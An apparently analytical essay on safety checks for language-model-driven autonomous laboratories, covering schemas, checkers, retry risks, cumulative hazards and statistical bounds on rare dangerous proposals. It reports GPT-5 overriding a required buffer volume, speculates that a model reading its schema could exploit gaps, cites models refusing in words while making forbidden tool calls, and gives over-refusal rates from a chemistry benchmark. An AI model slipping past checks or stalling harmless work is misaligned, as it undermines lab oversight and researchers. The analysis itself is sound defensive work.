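In a much larger campaign, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks relied on a check of finished records. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5 designed experiments to reduce the cost per gram of a fluorescent test protein. The experiments used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open cells.

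GPT-5 designed the experiments one plate at a time. Each design for a 384-well plate contained 78 different mixtures, each repeated in four wells, along with controls and reference samples. The model wrote each design as a structured record, and software checked it against a schema, which defines the fields a record must contain and the values they may take. The software checked the plate layout, the controls and the number of repeats, as well as whether every reagent was available and its volume was within the permitted range.

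Each well held a 20 µL mixture with fixed amounts of cell extract (5 µL), DNA solution (2 µL) and a standard buffer (2 µL), which left 11 µL for ingredients that GPT-5 could choose. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions themselves, and software filled them in from the approved records. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed, because some failed the check.

The campaign ran for six rounds over six months. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates in the results section of their preprint. OpenAI's announcement of 5 February 2026, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, gives more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, and the preprint's discussion section gives similar figures. The larger count presumably includes plates outside the six main rounds. The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous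 record of $698.

After running the 480 plates, the team found serious design errors in two of them. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required 2 µL of buffer to make room for other reagents, and the total came to more than 20 µL. The schema had no rule against this, so the team added one. In the other, GPT-5 wrote code that converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. Every well on that plate ended up with glucose and ribose as its only optional reagents, and no well produced any protein.

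Smith and colleagues take two bad plates out of 480 as evidence that hallucinations were rare, and they give the schema part of the credit. That is a good result for a first attempt. But the figure leaves out the designs that the schema rejected, so we can infer little from it about how often GPT-5 alone makes mistakes. The two errors also show how a schema differs from a verified set. Engineers wrote rules for the errors they expected, and designs with other errors passed.

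From the fourth round on, GPT-5 could also use a computer and read the schema. Reading it would be harmless with a verified set, because knowing what is on an approved list doesn't help anyone get something else past it. But if the rules have gaps, a model that can read them and is trying to fit in more reagents may be more likely to find a gap.

### A valid record can describe an explosion

A record listing sodium hydride as the base, DMSO as the solvent and 60 °C as the temperature has every field filled in correctly. If the laboratory stocks both chemicals and has a heater, the robot can run the reaction. A schema like Ginkgo's, applied to this kind of chemistry, would accept the record unless somebody had written a rule against it.

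OpenAI says the campaign's validation was meant to stop "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but can't be performed by a robot. Smith and colleagues likewise describe the schema in terms of availability, volumes and layout, and don't mention a hazard review of the reagents. The lack of such a review would probably have mattered little here, because the mixtures were mostly salts, sugars and other biochemicals in water, each well held less than a drop, and the usual temperature was 30 °C. People had also chosen the DNA, so GPT-5 couldn't decide which protein to make. OpenAI says it assesses the wider biosecurity risks of such models separately.

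If a laboratory copied the software for use with more reactive chemicals, the schema would still restrict the model to a menu, but a chemist would need to check that the options on it were safe.

### What a longer menu costs

A menu's main drawback is that it excludes unexpected ideas, which may be the reason for using a language model. In the laboratory notebook that it wrote alongside its designs, GPT-5 soon began proposing reagents that weren't on Ginkgo's menu. It proposed so many that the team asked it to rank them. The team then bought those that were commercially available and added them to the menu for the third or fourth round. Most of the enzymes that GPT-5 proposed were not for sale.

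Several of the more than 20 reagents that GPT-5 suggested, including glucose, potassium phosphate and the enzyme catalase, ended up in the best mixtures. It is hard to tell how much they contributed, because the team also improved the cell extract and the DNA and gave GPT-5 internet access and a paper describing the previous record. Still, a menu fixed on the first day would have excluded ingredients used in the best mixtures.

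The notebook was a sensible place for these ideas. GPT-5 could write anything there because the robots acted only on the records, and people decided between rounds what to add. A laboratory with a verified menu could likewise keep running experiments from it while reviewers consider proposed additions.

The amount of review an addition requires depends on how it combines with the existing options. In the toy example, a sixth solvent adds 4 × 6 = 24 conditions, one for each combination of base and temperature. An optional additive with ten choices requires much more review. Each of the 106 approved conditions can now have no additive or any one of the ten, which gives 106 × 11 = 1,166 conditions, of which 1,060 are new. Allowing up to two different additives at once raises the total to 5,936, and allowing up to three raises it to 18,656.

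Reviewers can save work by grouping conditions, as with the Mitsunobu reaction. The 106 conditions contain only 19 combinations of base and solvent, so ten additives create only 190 new mixtures to judge. But if 20 new reagents can each be present or absent, as in a campaign like Ginkgo's, there are 2²⁰ possible sets, or just over a million, without counting different amounts. That is too many to review one by one. The reviewers would need general rules, such as a limit on the total amount of oxidizer, and confidence that the rules cover every dangerous combination.

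A laboratory can keep the full guarantee by adding reagents a few at a time and reviewing what each one makes possible. If the model can name any reagent in any round, the laboratory has no finished list to check against and must judge each proposal as it arrives.

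## What does checking each proposal guarantee?

A checker accepts or rejects each proposal before the robot runs it. It can be a few lines of code, a second language model or a chemist who reads the plan.

### A checker defines a set

Suppose the checker is fixed, so it always gives the same verdict on the same proposal. It then divides all possible proposals into two groups, including proposals that nobody will ever write. The accepted group is

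A = {x : the checker accepts x}.

The argument for a verified set S works just as well with A in its place, on three conditions:

- A contains nothing dangerous.
- Every proposal goes through the checker.
- The robot runs exactly what the checker saw.

If these hold, every experiment is safe, whichever model, prompt or random seed produced it. If a model proposed sodium hydride in DMSO a thousand times, the checker would reject it every time. Checking proposals one at a time can therefore give a set-based guarantee, in which a test, rather than a list, defines the set. The gate that looks up each proposal in a verified list is also a checker, with its A written out in full.

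*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, defines its permitted region with a function cᵢ for each requirement. It permits x only if every cᵢ(x) ≤ 0. One function might be the reaction temperature minus the highest temperature allowed. Others might cover pressure, chemical compatibility or the order of steps.

The verdicts of a language model used as the checker are usually not fixed. Sampling, rounding and wording can change them, just as they can change a model's proposals. Each proposal then has a probability of getting through, so there is no single set A.

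The other two conditions depend on how the laboratory connects its software. Cartagena and Teixeira recorded 219 cases in which a model refused in words while making the forbidden tool call, even though the system prompt told it to check that actions were authorized. The checker therefore has to examine the command itself, not the text around it. The laboratory can also change between the check and the run, for example if another job uses the same heater. *Safe-SDL* proposes that, for each experiment, the software lock the equipment and record its state, simulate the experiment, test the simulated result against the limits, run the experiment, and confirm that the final state is the expected one.

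The robot may still fail to carry out what the checker approved. Such failures often go unnoticed until somebody finds an empty well, so *AEGIS* (2026), a system for open-source liquid-handling robots, combines a check of the code with monitoring of the physical run. Cameras won't catch everything, however. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark for recognizing laboratory hazards, points out that many of them, such as transparent glassware, are hard to see.

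### What a test makes harder

Reviewers can check a list line by line before the campaign. They can't do this with A, which may be infinite, so they have to reason about the rules or try examples. If they overlook a kind of experiment, the checker will still accept or reject it.

Some rules work even for ingredients nobody foresaw, because they don't depend on what the ingredients are. Suppose a rule limits each well to a total of 1 mg of ingredients other than water. Even powerful explosives release only a few kilojoules per gram, so the worst blast, even from an explosive nobody has discovered yet, would release a few joules, about as much as a book falling off a desk. But the rule doesn't prevent poisonous gases, and many experiments need more than 1 mg.

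A proposal written as free text can also leave out details that affect safety. "Mix 10 mL of concentrated sulfuric acid with 90 mL of water" describes at least two experiments: slowly adding the acid to the water, which is a standard procedure, and pouring the water into the acid, which can make it boil and spatter. The text also omits the rate of addition, the stirring and the cooling. A sound checker may accept a text t only if every experiment in E(t), the set of all experiments that fit t, is safe, so it would reject most recipes. It's more practical to have software fill in every detail first and then check the finished robot instructions.

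The checker also needs a rule for substances and combinations missing from its data. Many checkers rely on a compatibility table. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), for example, describes a simulated copy of the laboratory that rejects plans which break limits on container volume or stirring speed, or which combine reagents the table marks as hazardous. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turns written laboratory rules into software checks for a simulated robot, and treats two substances as compatible unless one appears on the other's list of incompatible substances. Sodium azide and dichloromethane can form an explosive, but the pair would pass if neither substance's list included the other.

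A laboratory can instead reject everything that nobody has approved. The checker then accepts a proposal only if it can match every ingredient to a known chemical structure and find an explicit approval for every pair. Missing information therefore leads to a rejected proposal rather than an accident. The checker still misses dangers that arise only when three ingredients are combined, unless reviewers must approve triples as well.

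The number of pairs to review grows quickly. A registry of 200 substances has 19,900 pairs, and each new substance adds at least 200 more. Until someone has reviewed them, the checker will reject some safe and perhaps valuable proposals. The rule also can't cover reaction products, because a new molecule isn't on any list. Whoever approves a pair of ingredients therefore has to consider what they might form.

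### How well do checkers recognize chemical hazards?

Yang and colleagues tested their checks on 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios. The rules started as ordinary sentences and had to be translated into a form that software can apply. For this step, the researchers compared simple text patterns, a language model trained for the job, and correct labels that people had written.

| Who or what translated the rules | Unsafe scenarios caught, of 70 | Safe scenarios flagged, of 30 |
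|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 34 | 9 |
| Trained language model | 41 | 7 |
| People | 54 | 4 |

Even with perfect translation, the system missed 16 of the 70 unsafe scenarios, or 23%. All 16 needed a kind of check that the team hadn't built, such as tracking reactions that release heat. The hand-labelled rules caught the other 54. The 23% is therefore an average of a 0% miss rate for hazards within the system's scope and a 100% miss rate for hazards outside it. These scenarios were simulated and designed to stress the system, so the figures don't predict a miss rate for a real laboratory, but any set of rules will miss hazards that it has no check for.

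A language model has been trained on text about far more hazards than anyone could write rules for, and it can at least try to assess an unfamiliar mixture. Models did poorly on older tests. In *LabSafety Bench* (2024), no model scored above 70% on identifying hazards, and letting models look up reference material often made them perform worse. In *ChEmREF* (2025), the best models answered 63.9% of multiple-choice questions from hazardous-materials exams correctly and scored 52.7% on advice for responding to chemical incidents. *LabSafety Bench* tested models from the time of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and current models are much stronger, so I expect higher scores today.

 

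Newer results show uneven progress. *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) asked eleven models how to make 282 molecules, ranging from harmless ones to explosives and chemical weapons. This tests whether a model recognizes a dangerous product, which is a question of misuse, but not whether it recognizes a dangerous reaction. At the highest reasoning setting, Claude Fable 5 refused about 94% of the controlled or hazardous targets, GPT-5.5 about 85%, GPT-5.6 Sol about 64% and Claude Opus 5 about 33%. Muse Spark 1.1 refused nearly all of those targets, but it also refused about 95% of the harmless molecules when the prompt gave their structures, so a checker that behaved this way would stop most research.

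Refusals also depended on how the prompt identified the molecule. Using a catalogue number instead of a text code for the structure raised refusals by about 15 percentage points for substances banned in sport and lowered them by about 7 points for chemical weapons. A fixed checker shouldn't give two verdicts on one molecule, so ordinary software should convert every identifier to a standard structure first. GPT-5.5 also did noticeably worse on designer drugs, many of which are close relatives of controlled substances, than on the controlled substances themselves. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may be memorizing known dangers without understanding them. Unfamiliar chemicals are the main concern for a checker of open-ended proposals.

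They also asked models to predict whether real reactions from their own laboratory had worked. A simple statistical model beat every language model on every type of reaction, except for Claude Opus 5 on one type. Predicting danger is a different task, but a checker that has to predict what a new mixture will do probably needs much of the same knowledge.

### How small miss rates add up

If a checker sometimes accepts dangerous proposals, the laboratory no longer has a set-based guarantee, and its risk depends on the model again. Let the unsafe-proposal rate u be the probability that a proposal is dangerous, and let the miss rate m be the probability that the checker accepts a dangerous proposal. The probability that a proposal is both dangerous and accepted is u × m.

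Suppose 1% of proposals are dangerous and the checker misses 2% of those. The chance is then 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. Over n independent proposals, the chance of at least one dangerous run is

1 − (1 − um)ⁿ.

For 1,000 proposals this is 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. Few laboratories would accept an 18% chance of an explosion, even with a checker that catches 98% of dangers. The miss rate would have to fall to about 0.1% to bring that chance below 1% with the same model.

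The formula treats the miss rate m as one number, which can be misleading when a checker can't detect some kinds of hazard. With Yang and colleagues' hand-labelled rules, the miss rate would be near zero for a model whose dangerous proposals all involved known incompatible pairs. If the results led the same model to propose mixtures that release a lot of heat instead, the miss rate could rise to 100% even if the checker stayed the same.

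A second checker helps most if it misses different dangerous proposals from the first. If one checker misses 2% of dangerous proposals, another misses 10%, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.2%. If the second misses everything the first does, together they still miss 2%. *AEGIS* recommends screening first with a model that is cheap to run, then using a more capable but still fallible language model. But if the first model decides which proposals the second sees, the second can't catch any danger the first wrongly clears.

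### Asking again until a proposal passes

So far we have assumed that a rejected proposal leaves a gap in the schedule. Most laboratories would rather ask the model for another proposal, which changes the risk.

Let r be the false-rejection rate, the probability that the checker rejects a safe proposal. One attempt can end in acceptance in two ways. The proposal is dangerous and the checker misses it, with probability um, or it is safe and the checker accepts it, with probability (1 − u)(1 − r). The total probability of acceptance is

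a = um + (1 − u)(1 − r).

The first accepted proposal arrives on attempt k only if the previous k − 1 attempts all failed. The probability that it arrives on attempt k and is dangerous is therefore (1 − a)ᵏ⁻¹ × um. Adding this up over all k gives um / a, so

P(dangerous | accepted) = um / [um + (1 − u)(1 − r)].

Suppose 90% of proposals are dangerous, and the checker misses 2% of dangerous proposals and rejects 30% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 900 are dangerous and 18 of those pass. Of the 100 safe ones, 70 pass. The robot would run 88 experiments, and 18 of them, or about 20%, would be dangerous.

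The table keeps the same checker and varies the model.

| Proposals that are dangerous | Accepted proposals that are dangerous | Average attempts per accepted proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.3% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.8% | 2.8 |
| 90% | 20% | 11 |
| 99% | 74% | 37 |

Passing the check multiplies the odds that a proposal is dangerous by m / (1 − r), which is 0.02 / 0.7, or about 1/35. If 90% of proposals are dangerous, the odds fall from 9 to 1 before the check to about 1 to 4 among those that pass. Rejecting more proposals isn't always safer, because a checker with the same 2% miss rate that rejected 95% of safe proposals would reduce the odds by a factor of only 2.5.

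An unsafe-proposal rate of 90% would be extreme for a whole campaign, but a model can keep returning to one idea. In the Liverpool restarts, one family of recipes was rare until the model could read past results, and then it made up most of the proposals. If such a family were unsafe, most of the proposals would be too.

Retrying is riskier still if the checker's verdicts are random. Suppose a language model acting as the checker has a 2% chance of accepting a certain dangerous proposal on each check. If the proposer submits it 50 times, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Storing each rejection and applying it to every later copy prevents this, provided the software can recognize reworded copies.

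Limiting retries also reduces the risk. With the 90% model, three attempts produce a dangerous run about 5% of the time, compared with 20% if the software keeps asking until it accepts a proposal. The share of accepted proposals that are dangerous is still 20%, but about 76% of the time all three proposals are rejected and nothing runs. With the 1% model, this happens only about 3% of the time. Three rejections in a row are therefore a useful warning, and the software should respond by stopping and calling a person.

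### Hazards that build up between experiments

A campaign can be dangerous even if every experiment in it is safe by itself. Suppose one experiment leaves hydrochloric acid and another, a week later, leaves bleach. A checker that evaluates each proposal alone could rightly accept both. If the robot empties the leftover acid and bleach into the same waste bottle, they produce chlorine, a poisonous gas.

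Quantities build up too. Suppose a waste bottle can safely hold 5 g of a certain oxidizer and each experiment adds 0.1 g. Each experiment is well within the limit on its own, but the 51st brings the total to 5.1 g.

A checker can handle this if it records the laboratory's state, including what is in each container. Let s be the current state, f(s, x) the state after experiment x, and K the set of states that people consider safe. The checker accepts x only if the laboratory stays in K during the experiment and f(s, x) is also in K. If the laboratory starts in K, it therefore stays in K through every accepted experiment. The guarantee is again based on a set, but the set now contains laboratory states, and the checker may accept a proposal in one state and reject it in another.

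K should include only states that are safe to leave alone or that the laboratory can always get out of safely. Otherwise the checker could allow a mixture that is fine now but will overheat in an hour if nobody cools it. *Safe-SDL* similarly distinguishes between the region where the laboratory may operate and the states from which it can always remain in that region.

Yang and colleagues' system keeps this kind of memory by tracking each container's contents, volume, temperature and capacity, and updating the record after every permitted action. One rule blocks a transfer if the chemical being added is incompatible with what the container already holds, as hydrochloric acid is with bleach. Ordinary software keeps the record and applies the rules, so the record can't be lost when a language model's context window fills up.

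The record also has to include experiments that the checker has approved but the robot hasn't yet run. If the waste bottle contains 4.9 g of oxidizer and two requests for 0.1 g arrive at the same time, each passes alone, but together they exceed the limit. Software can prevent this by reserving space for the first request before checking the second.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) offers some evidence that checks of this kind matter in practice. In a physical campaign, a language-model agent made 465 tool calls, and software refused or deferred 12 of them, none of which was a chemical hazard. Three would have queued a well that was already in the queue, three repeated an identical call, and two competed with another request for the same instrument. Only one was unrelated to other requests; it was made before a person had enabled the agent. Software that checked each request alone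 would probably have let most of the 12 through.

The software's memory is only as accurate as the measurements behind it. The Liverpool robot often dispensed the wrong amount of powder, so a record of the requested amounts would have diverged from the vials' actual contents. To enforce a limit on a hazardous substance, the software should record the largest amount the robot might have added. It also has no record of a bottle that somebody topped up by hand.

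### Chemists as the checker

A project by OpenAI and the chemistry company Molecule.one shows how expert review can work when a model isn't limited to a fixed set of options. The two companies connected GPT-5.4 to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry software and automated laboratory, and asked it to improve Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that uses copper to join carbon to nitrogen. The model chose to focus on primary sulfonamides, a group of molecules that usually give low yields in this reaction. Stan Jastrzębski, who led the project for Molecule.one, writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the model "was not choosing from a fixed menu" of additives or conditions.

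OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a three-month project in which the system generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and chemists reviewed the few at the top and chose four to test. The ranking made expert review feasible, since reading 3,000 proposals at ten minutes each would take 500 hours. The rest never reached the robot, so nobody needed to check them for hazards. But the ranking used criteria such as practicality and novelty, so a high rank was no evidence of safety.

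In the best-known of the four proposals, the model suggested adding mild oxidants such as TEMPO, with stronger oxidants for comparison. Its final plan, as summarized in OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*, used mixtures of DMSO and water for all ten conditions in the first round, including those with strong oxidants. The chemists' largest correction was to avoid DMSO, because they worried it could react with the stronger oxidants.

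Earlier in its reasoning, GPT-5.4 had dropped hydrogen peroxide, partly because the peroxide can oxidize DMSO, but it treated that reaction as a cause of inconsistent results and kept DMSO alongside other strong oxidants. The chemists may have been worried about spoiled comparisons as well as danger; OpenAI doesn't specify. Either way, a model can state a fact in one step of its reasoning and fail to apply it in another, which is a good reason to have a separate checker.

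The robot's experiments also differed from the plan in other ways. Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues report in *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings* that they used other solvents, such as diglyme and dioxane, and half as much of the strong oxidants. They also tested hydrogen peroxide and Oxone, which the model had excluded from its final plan. A safety verdict on that plan would not have covered these experiments, so the later version needed its own review. OpenAI states that chemists reviewed the experimental plans and kept control of the laboratory.

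The first round applied 53 sets of conditions to the same 96 pairs of molecules, and the second round's 4,992 reactions work out to 52 more sets. A chemist could therefore review 105 sets of conditions, keeping in mind the most hazardous of the 96 pairs, instead of reviewing 10,080 reactions one by one.

The small scale provided further protection. Each reaction had a volume of 28.6 µL and contained about 0.4 micromoles of the sulfonamide, so even a violent reaction in one well would have released little energy. This reasoning doesn't extend to the combined waste, since all 10,080 reactions together come to almost 290 mL. GPT-5.4's plan included a chemical to destroy leftover oxidant after each reaction, which would also make the waste less reactive. When chemists repeated some reactions by hand, they used about 560 times as much material, so a safety judgment based on the small wells would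 not have covered those reactions. At the larger scale, the only conditions they compared were TEMPO and no added oxidant, so they did not use the strong oxidants.

The open-ended approach led to the use of TEMPO, which raised the average yield from 16.6% to 25.2% under the best conditions. A checker that rejected every unapproved substance might well have rejected TEMPO at first, since chemists had rarely used it for this reaction. Discarding the idea would have been a mistake, but sending it to a chemist for review would have taken little effort.

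The project doesn't show how reliable the chemists were as checkers. They caught one questionable solvent, but there is no count of the problems they missed, and only four proposals reached the laboratory. Reviewers who missed one dangerous plan in five could easily have had the same record.

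## What can repeated testing show about how often proposals are dangerous?

A laboratory that can't list everything its model might propose can still run the model many times, send nothing to the robot, and count the dangerous proposals. Even if the count is zero, the model may still propose something dangerous on occasion. How high the true rate could be depends on the number of tests, how much they differ from one another, and whether their prompts resemble those in the real campaign.

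### The bound from a clean test

Suppose a laboratory draws n independent proposals and finds none dangerous. If the unsafe-proposal rate were u, this would happen with probability (1 − u)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 clean proposals, the bound is 0.1%, which means that a model with a higher rate of dangerous proposals would pass the same test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%.

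If 0.1% of proposals are dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous proposal in 1,000 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Clean proposals | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of a dangerous proposal in the next 1,000, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 29,956 as the exact number for a rate of 1 in 10,000 and compares such figures with the sizes of public safety tests. AdvBench, a widely cited set, has 520 prompts. A model that produced harmful text once in 1,000 answers would complete it without a failure 59% of the time. A model that did so once in 100 answers would have a clean result only 0.5% of the time, so the test is quite informative about rates that high.

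A single dangerous proposal raises the bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so the laboratory would need about 4,740 samples instead of 3,000 to bring the bound back to 0.1%. If it fixes the prompt, it can't restart the count from zero without making an assumption. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), a paper on testing safety-critical software, cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the old failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing.

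### Repeats of the same prompt

The formula assumes independent samples. Suppose 3,000 proposals come from 20 prompts, with 150 from each, and every prompt gives either only safe proposals or only dangerous ones. The repeats then add no information, so the laboratory has in effect run 20 trials, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%.

Most models will fall between this extreme and full independence, a range that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes as a sliding scale. To account for this, survey statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of samples per prompt and ρ is the correlation between samples from the same prompt. Dividing the number of samples by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The table shows the effective sample size for 20 prompts with 150 samples each.

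| Correlation within a prompt (ρ) | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1,205 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 189 | 1.6% |
| 0.258 | 76 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

The correlation of 0.258 comes from *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular people in their answers. With 20 answers per prompt, that correlation reduced 2,400 answers to an effective sample size of 407. The correlation for dangerous chemistry could be higher or lower, and a test that finds no dangerous proposals can't measure it, because every result is the same. Measuring the correlation for something more common, such as whether the model proposes DMSO, would give a laboratory only a rough guide. Kaur also warns that putting an effective sample size into the zero-failure formula is an approximation, and prefers a statistical model that lets the rate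 vary between prompts.

A simpler method is to take one proposal from each of 3,000 different prompts. If the laboratory draws the prompts at random from the mix it expects to use, the results are independent, and the 0.1% bound on the average rate across that mix holds however consistent the model is on each prompt. But 3,000 rewordings of one request about one reaction would still be a cluster. The reaction, wording, attached documents, tool results and record of past experiments all need to vary, along with the random seed.

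Repeated testing can still show which prompts are risky. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models. At temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A laboratory that will send nearly the same prompt hundreds of times should therefore test it more than once.

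An average rate also doesn't show how dangerous proposals are spread across campaigns. A rate of 0.1% could mean one dangerous proposal in every campaign of 1,000, or it could mean that 99 campaigns in 100 have none and the other has 100, perhaps because an early result led the model to a hazardous family of recipes. To bound the chance that a campaign contains any dangerous proposals, the laboratory can simulate whole campaigns and count each one as a single trial. About 300 campaigns with no dangerous proposals would give a bound of 1%. That takes 300,000 proposals and a program that generates a plausible result for each experiment, which the model can use to choose the next one.

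### Test prompts and real prompts

Like GenCtrl's estimates, a clean test result applies only to the mix of prompts sampled. Kaur points out that all the harm could come from prompts that are common in use but extremely rare in the test, so testing more prompts from the wrong mix doesn't help.

OpenAI tries to get a realistic mix of test conversations by reusing real ones. For *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its researchers removed the old model's last reply from each conversation, had the new model write a replacement, and measured how often the replacements showed unwanted behaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and compared their estimates with the rates after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically give an estimate of about 7 or 15. The worst errors were around a factor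 of ten. The researchers say the method can't measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

A laboratory could do the same with its old campaigns by cutting off each record after every batch and having the new model propose the next one. These prompts would contain real yields, tool failures and long histories, which invented prompts often lack. But a new campaign usually concerns a new reaction, so its prompts will differ from the old ones in a way that matters for hazards. OpenAI faces a milder version of this problem when people change how they use a new model. But in its tests, much of the error, including most of the largest errors, came from imperfect copies of the software around the model. A simulated campaign should therefore use the same tools and settings as the real one.

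### The limit for very rare failures

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and nuclear plant software long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a requirement that the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testing until the first failure would take, on average, over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

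Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. They showed that after software has run for some period without failure, an observer with no other knowledge should give even odds that it will run without failure for another period of the same length. In general, after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of running t more without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). If we count proposals instead of hours, a test of 3,000 proposals with none dangerous gives a 75% chance that the next 1,000 will include no dangerous ones, and so a 25% chance that they will include at least one. The 25% is lower than the earlier 63% because it averages over all the rates that the test leaves possible, while the 63% assumes the highest rate that the bound allows.

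A chemistry laboratory is better placed than an aircraft maker to show by testing that failures are rare. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, their estimate of a million years of testing falls to 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day. A model that chooses 1,000 experiments over six months is such a system. Showing that it has at most a 1% chance of proposing anything dangerous in that time takes about 300,000 samples with no dangerous proposals. If each sample takes ten seconds and 100 run in parallel, the testing takes under nine hours.

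Somebody then has to decide whether each of those proposals is dangerous. At ten minutes each, that is 50,000 hours of work, or about 25 years for one chemist. A program would have to do most of it, and no number of samples will reveal a kind of hazard that the program can't detect. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe a similar problem in their own field: cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so the doubt is now about the test equipment and whatever judges the results. They also reject the fixed limits on what testing can establish, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, that other writers had attributed to them. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

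### Combining a test with prior evidence

Testing is rarely the only evidence. A chemist may have good reason to think that a model is safe, perhaps because the stockroom holds few reagents that react violently. Bayesian statistics can combine this belief with test results, but it normally requires a full prior distribution (a probability for every possible failure rate), which nobody can justify for a failure that has never happened.

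Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't require a full prior distribution. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an expert who is 90% confident that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic estimate after the test.

Suppose a chemist is 90% confident that the unsafe-proposal rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and the model then produces 3,000 clean proposals. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% at a single higher rate. The worst value for that higher rate is about 1 in 2,300, because the clean test would have almost ruled out a much higher rate, and a rate barely above 1 in 10,000 would barely raise the expected rate.

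| Evidence | Chance that the next proposal is dangerous |
|---|---|
| The chemist's judgement alone | Up to 10% |
| 3,000 clean proposals alone, with every rate equally likely beforehand | About 1 in 3,000 |
| Both | At most about 1 in 8,800 |

The judgement alone is almost useless, because the chemist's 10% doubt could be entirely about a model that makes only dangerous proposals. The test rules that out. Together, the judgement and the test limit the chance of a dangerous proposal in the next 1,000 to about 11%, compared with 25% from the test alone.

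This is a real gain, but it depends on the 90% having some basis. Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical of strong prior beliefs about software, and they calculate how little confidence a good track record justifies. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe campaigns, the chance that the eleventh is safe would therefore be 11/12, or 92%, and only if it resembled the others.

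### Estimating rates too small to observe

Other methods are meant to estimate an event's rate from far fewer samples than it would take to see the event. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several on transformers with one to four layers. Each method estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice, for tokens with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running more than four billion inputs, then limited each method to 65,536.

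Their most successful methods used importance sampling, which draws samples from a different distribution where the rare event is common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model proposes sodium hydride in DMSO once in 10,000 proposals, and a modified version does so once in ten. Each time the modified version proposes it, the laboratory counts 0.001 of an event, because the original is 1,000 times less likely to do so. In 500 samples, the original would probably never propose the mixture, but the modified version would propose it about 50 times, and 50 × 0.001 / 500 gives the original's rate of 1 in 10,000.

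Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and extending it to rare values. This did better than plain sampling but usually worse than importance sampling. Their main version treats two parts of that activity as independent when they are only uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as a possible source of bias.

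#### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study whole answers from commercial-scale models. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts, and extrapolate the trend to larger numbers of prompts.

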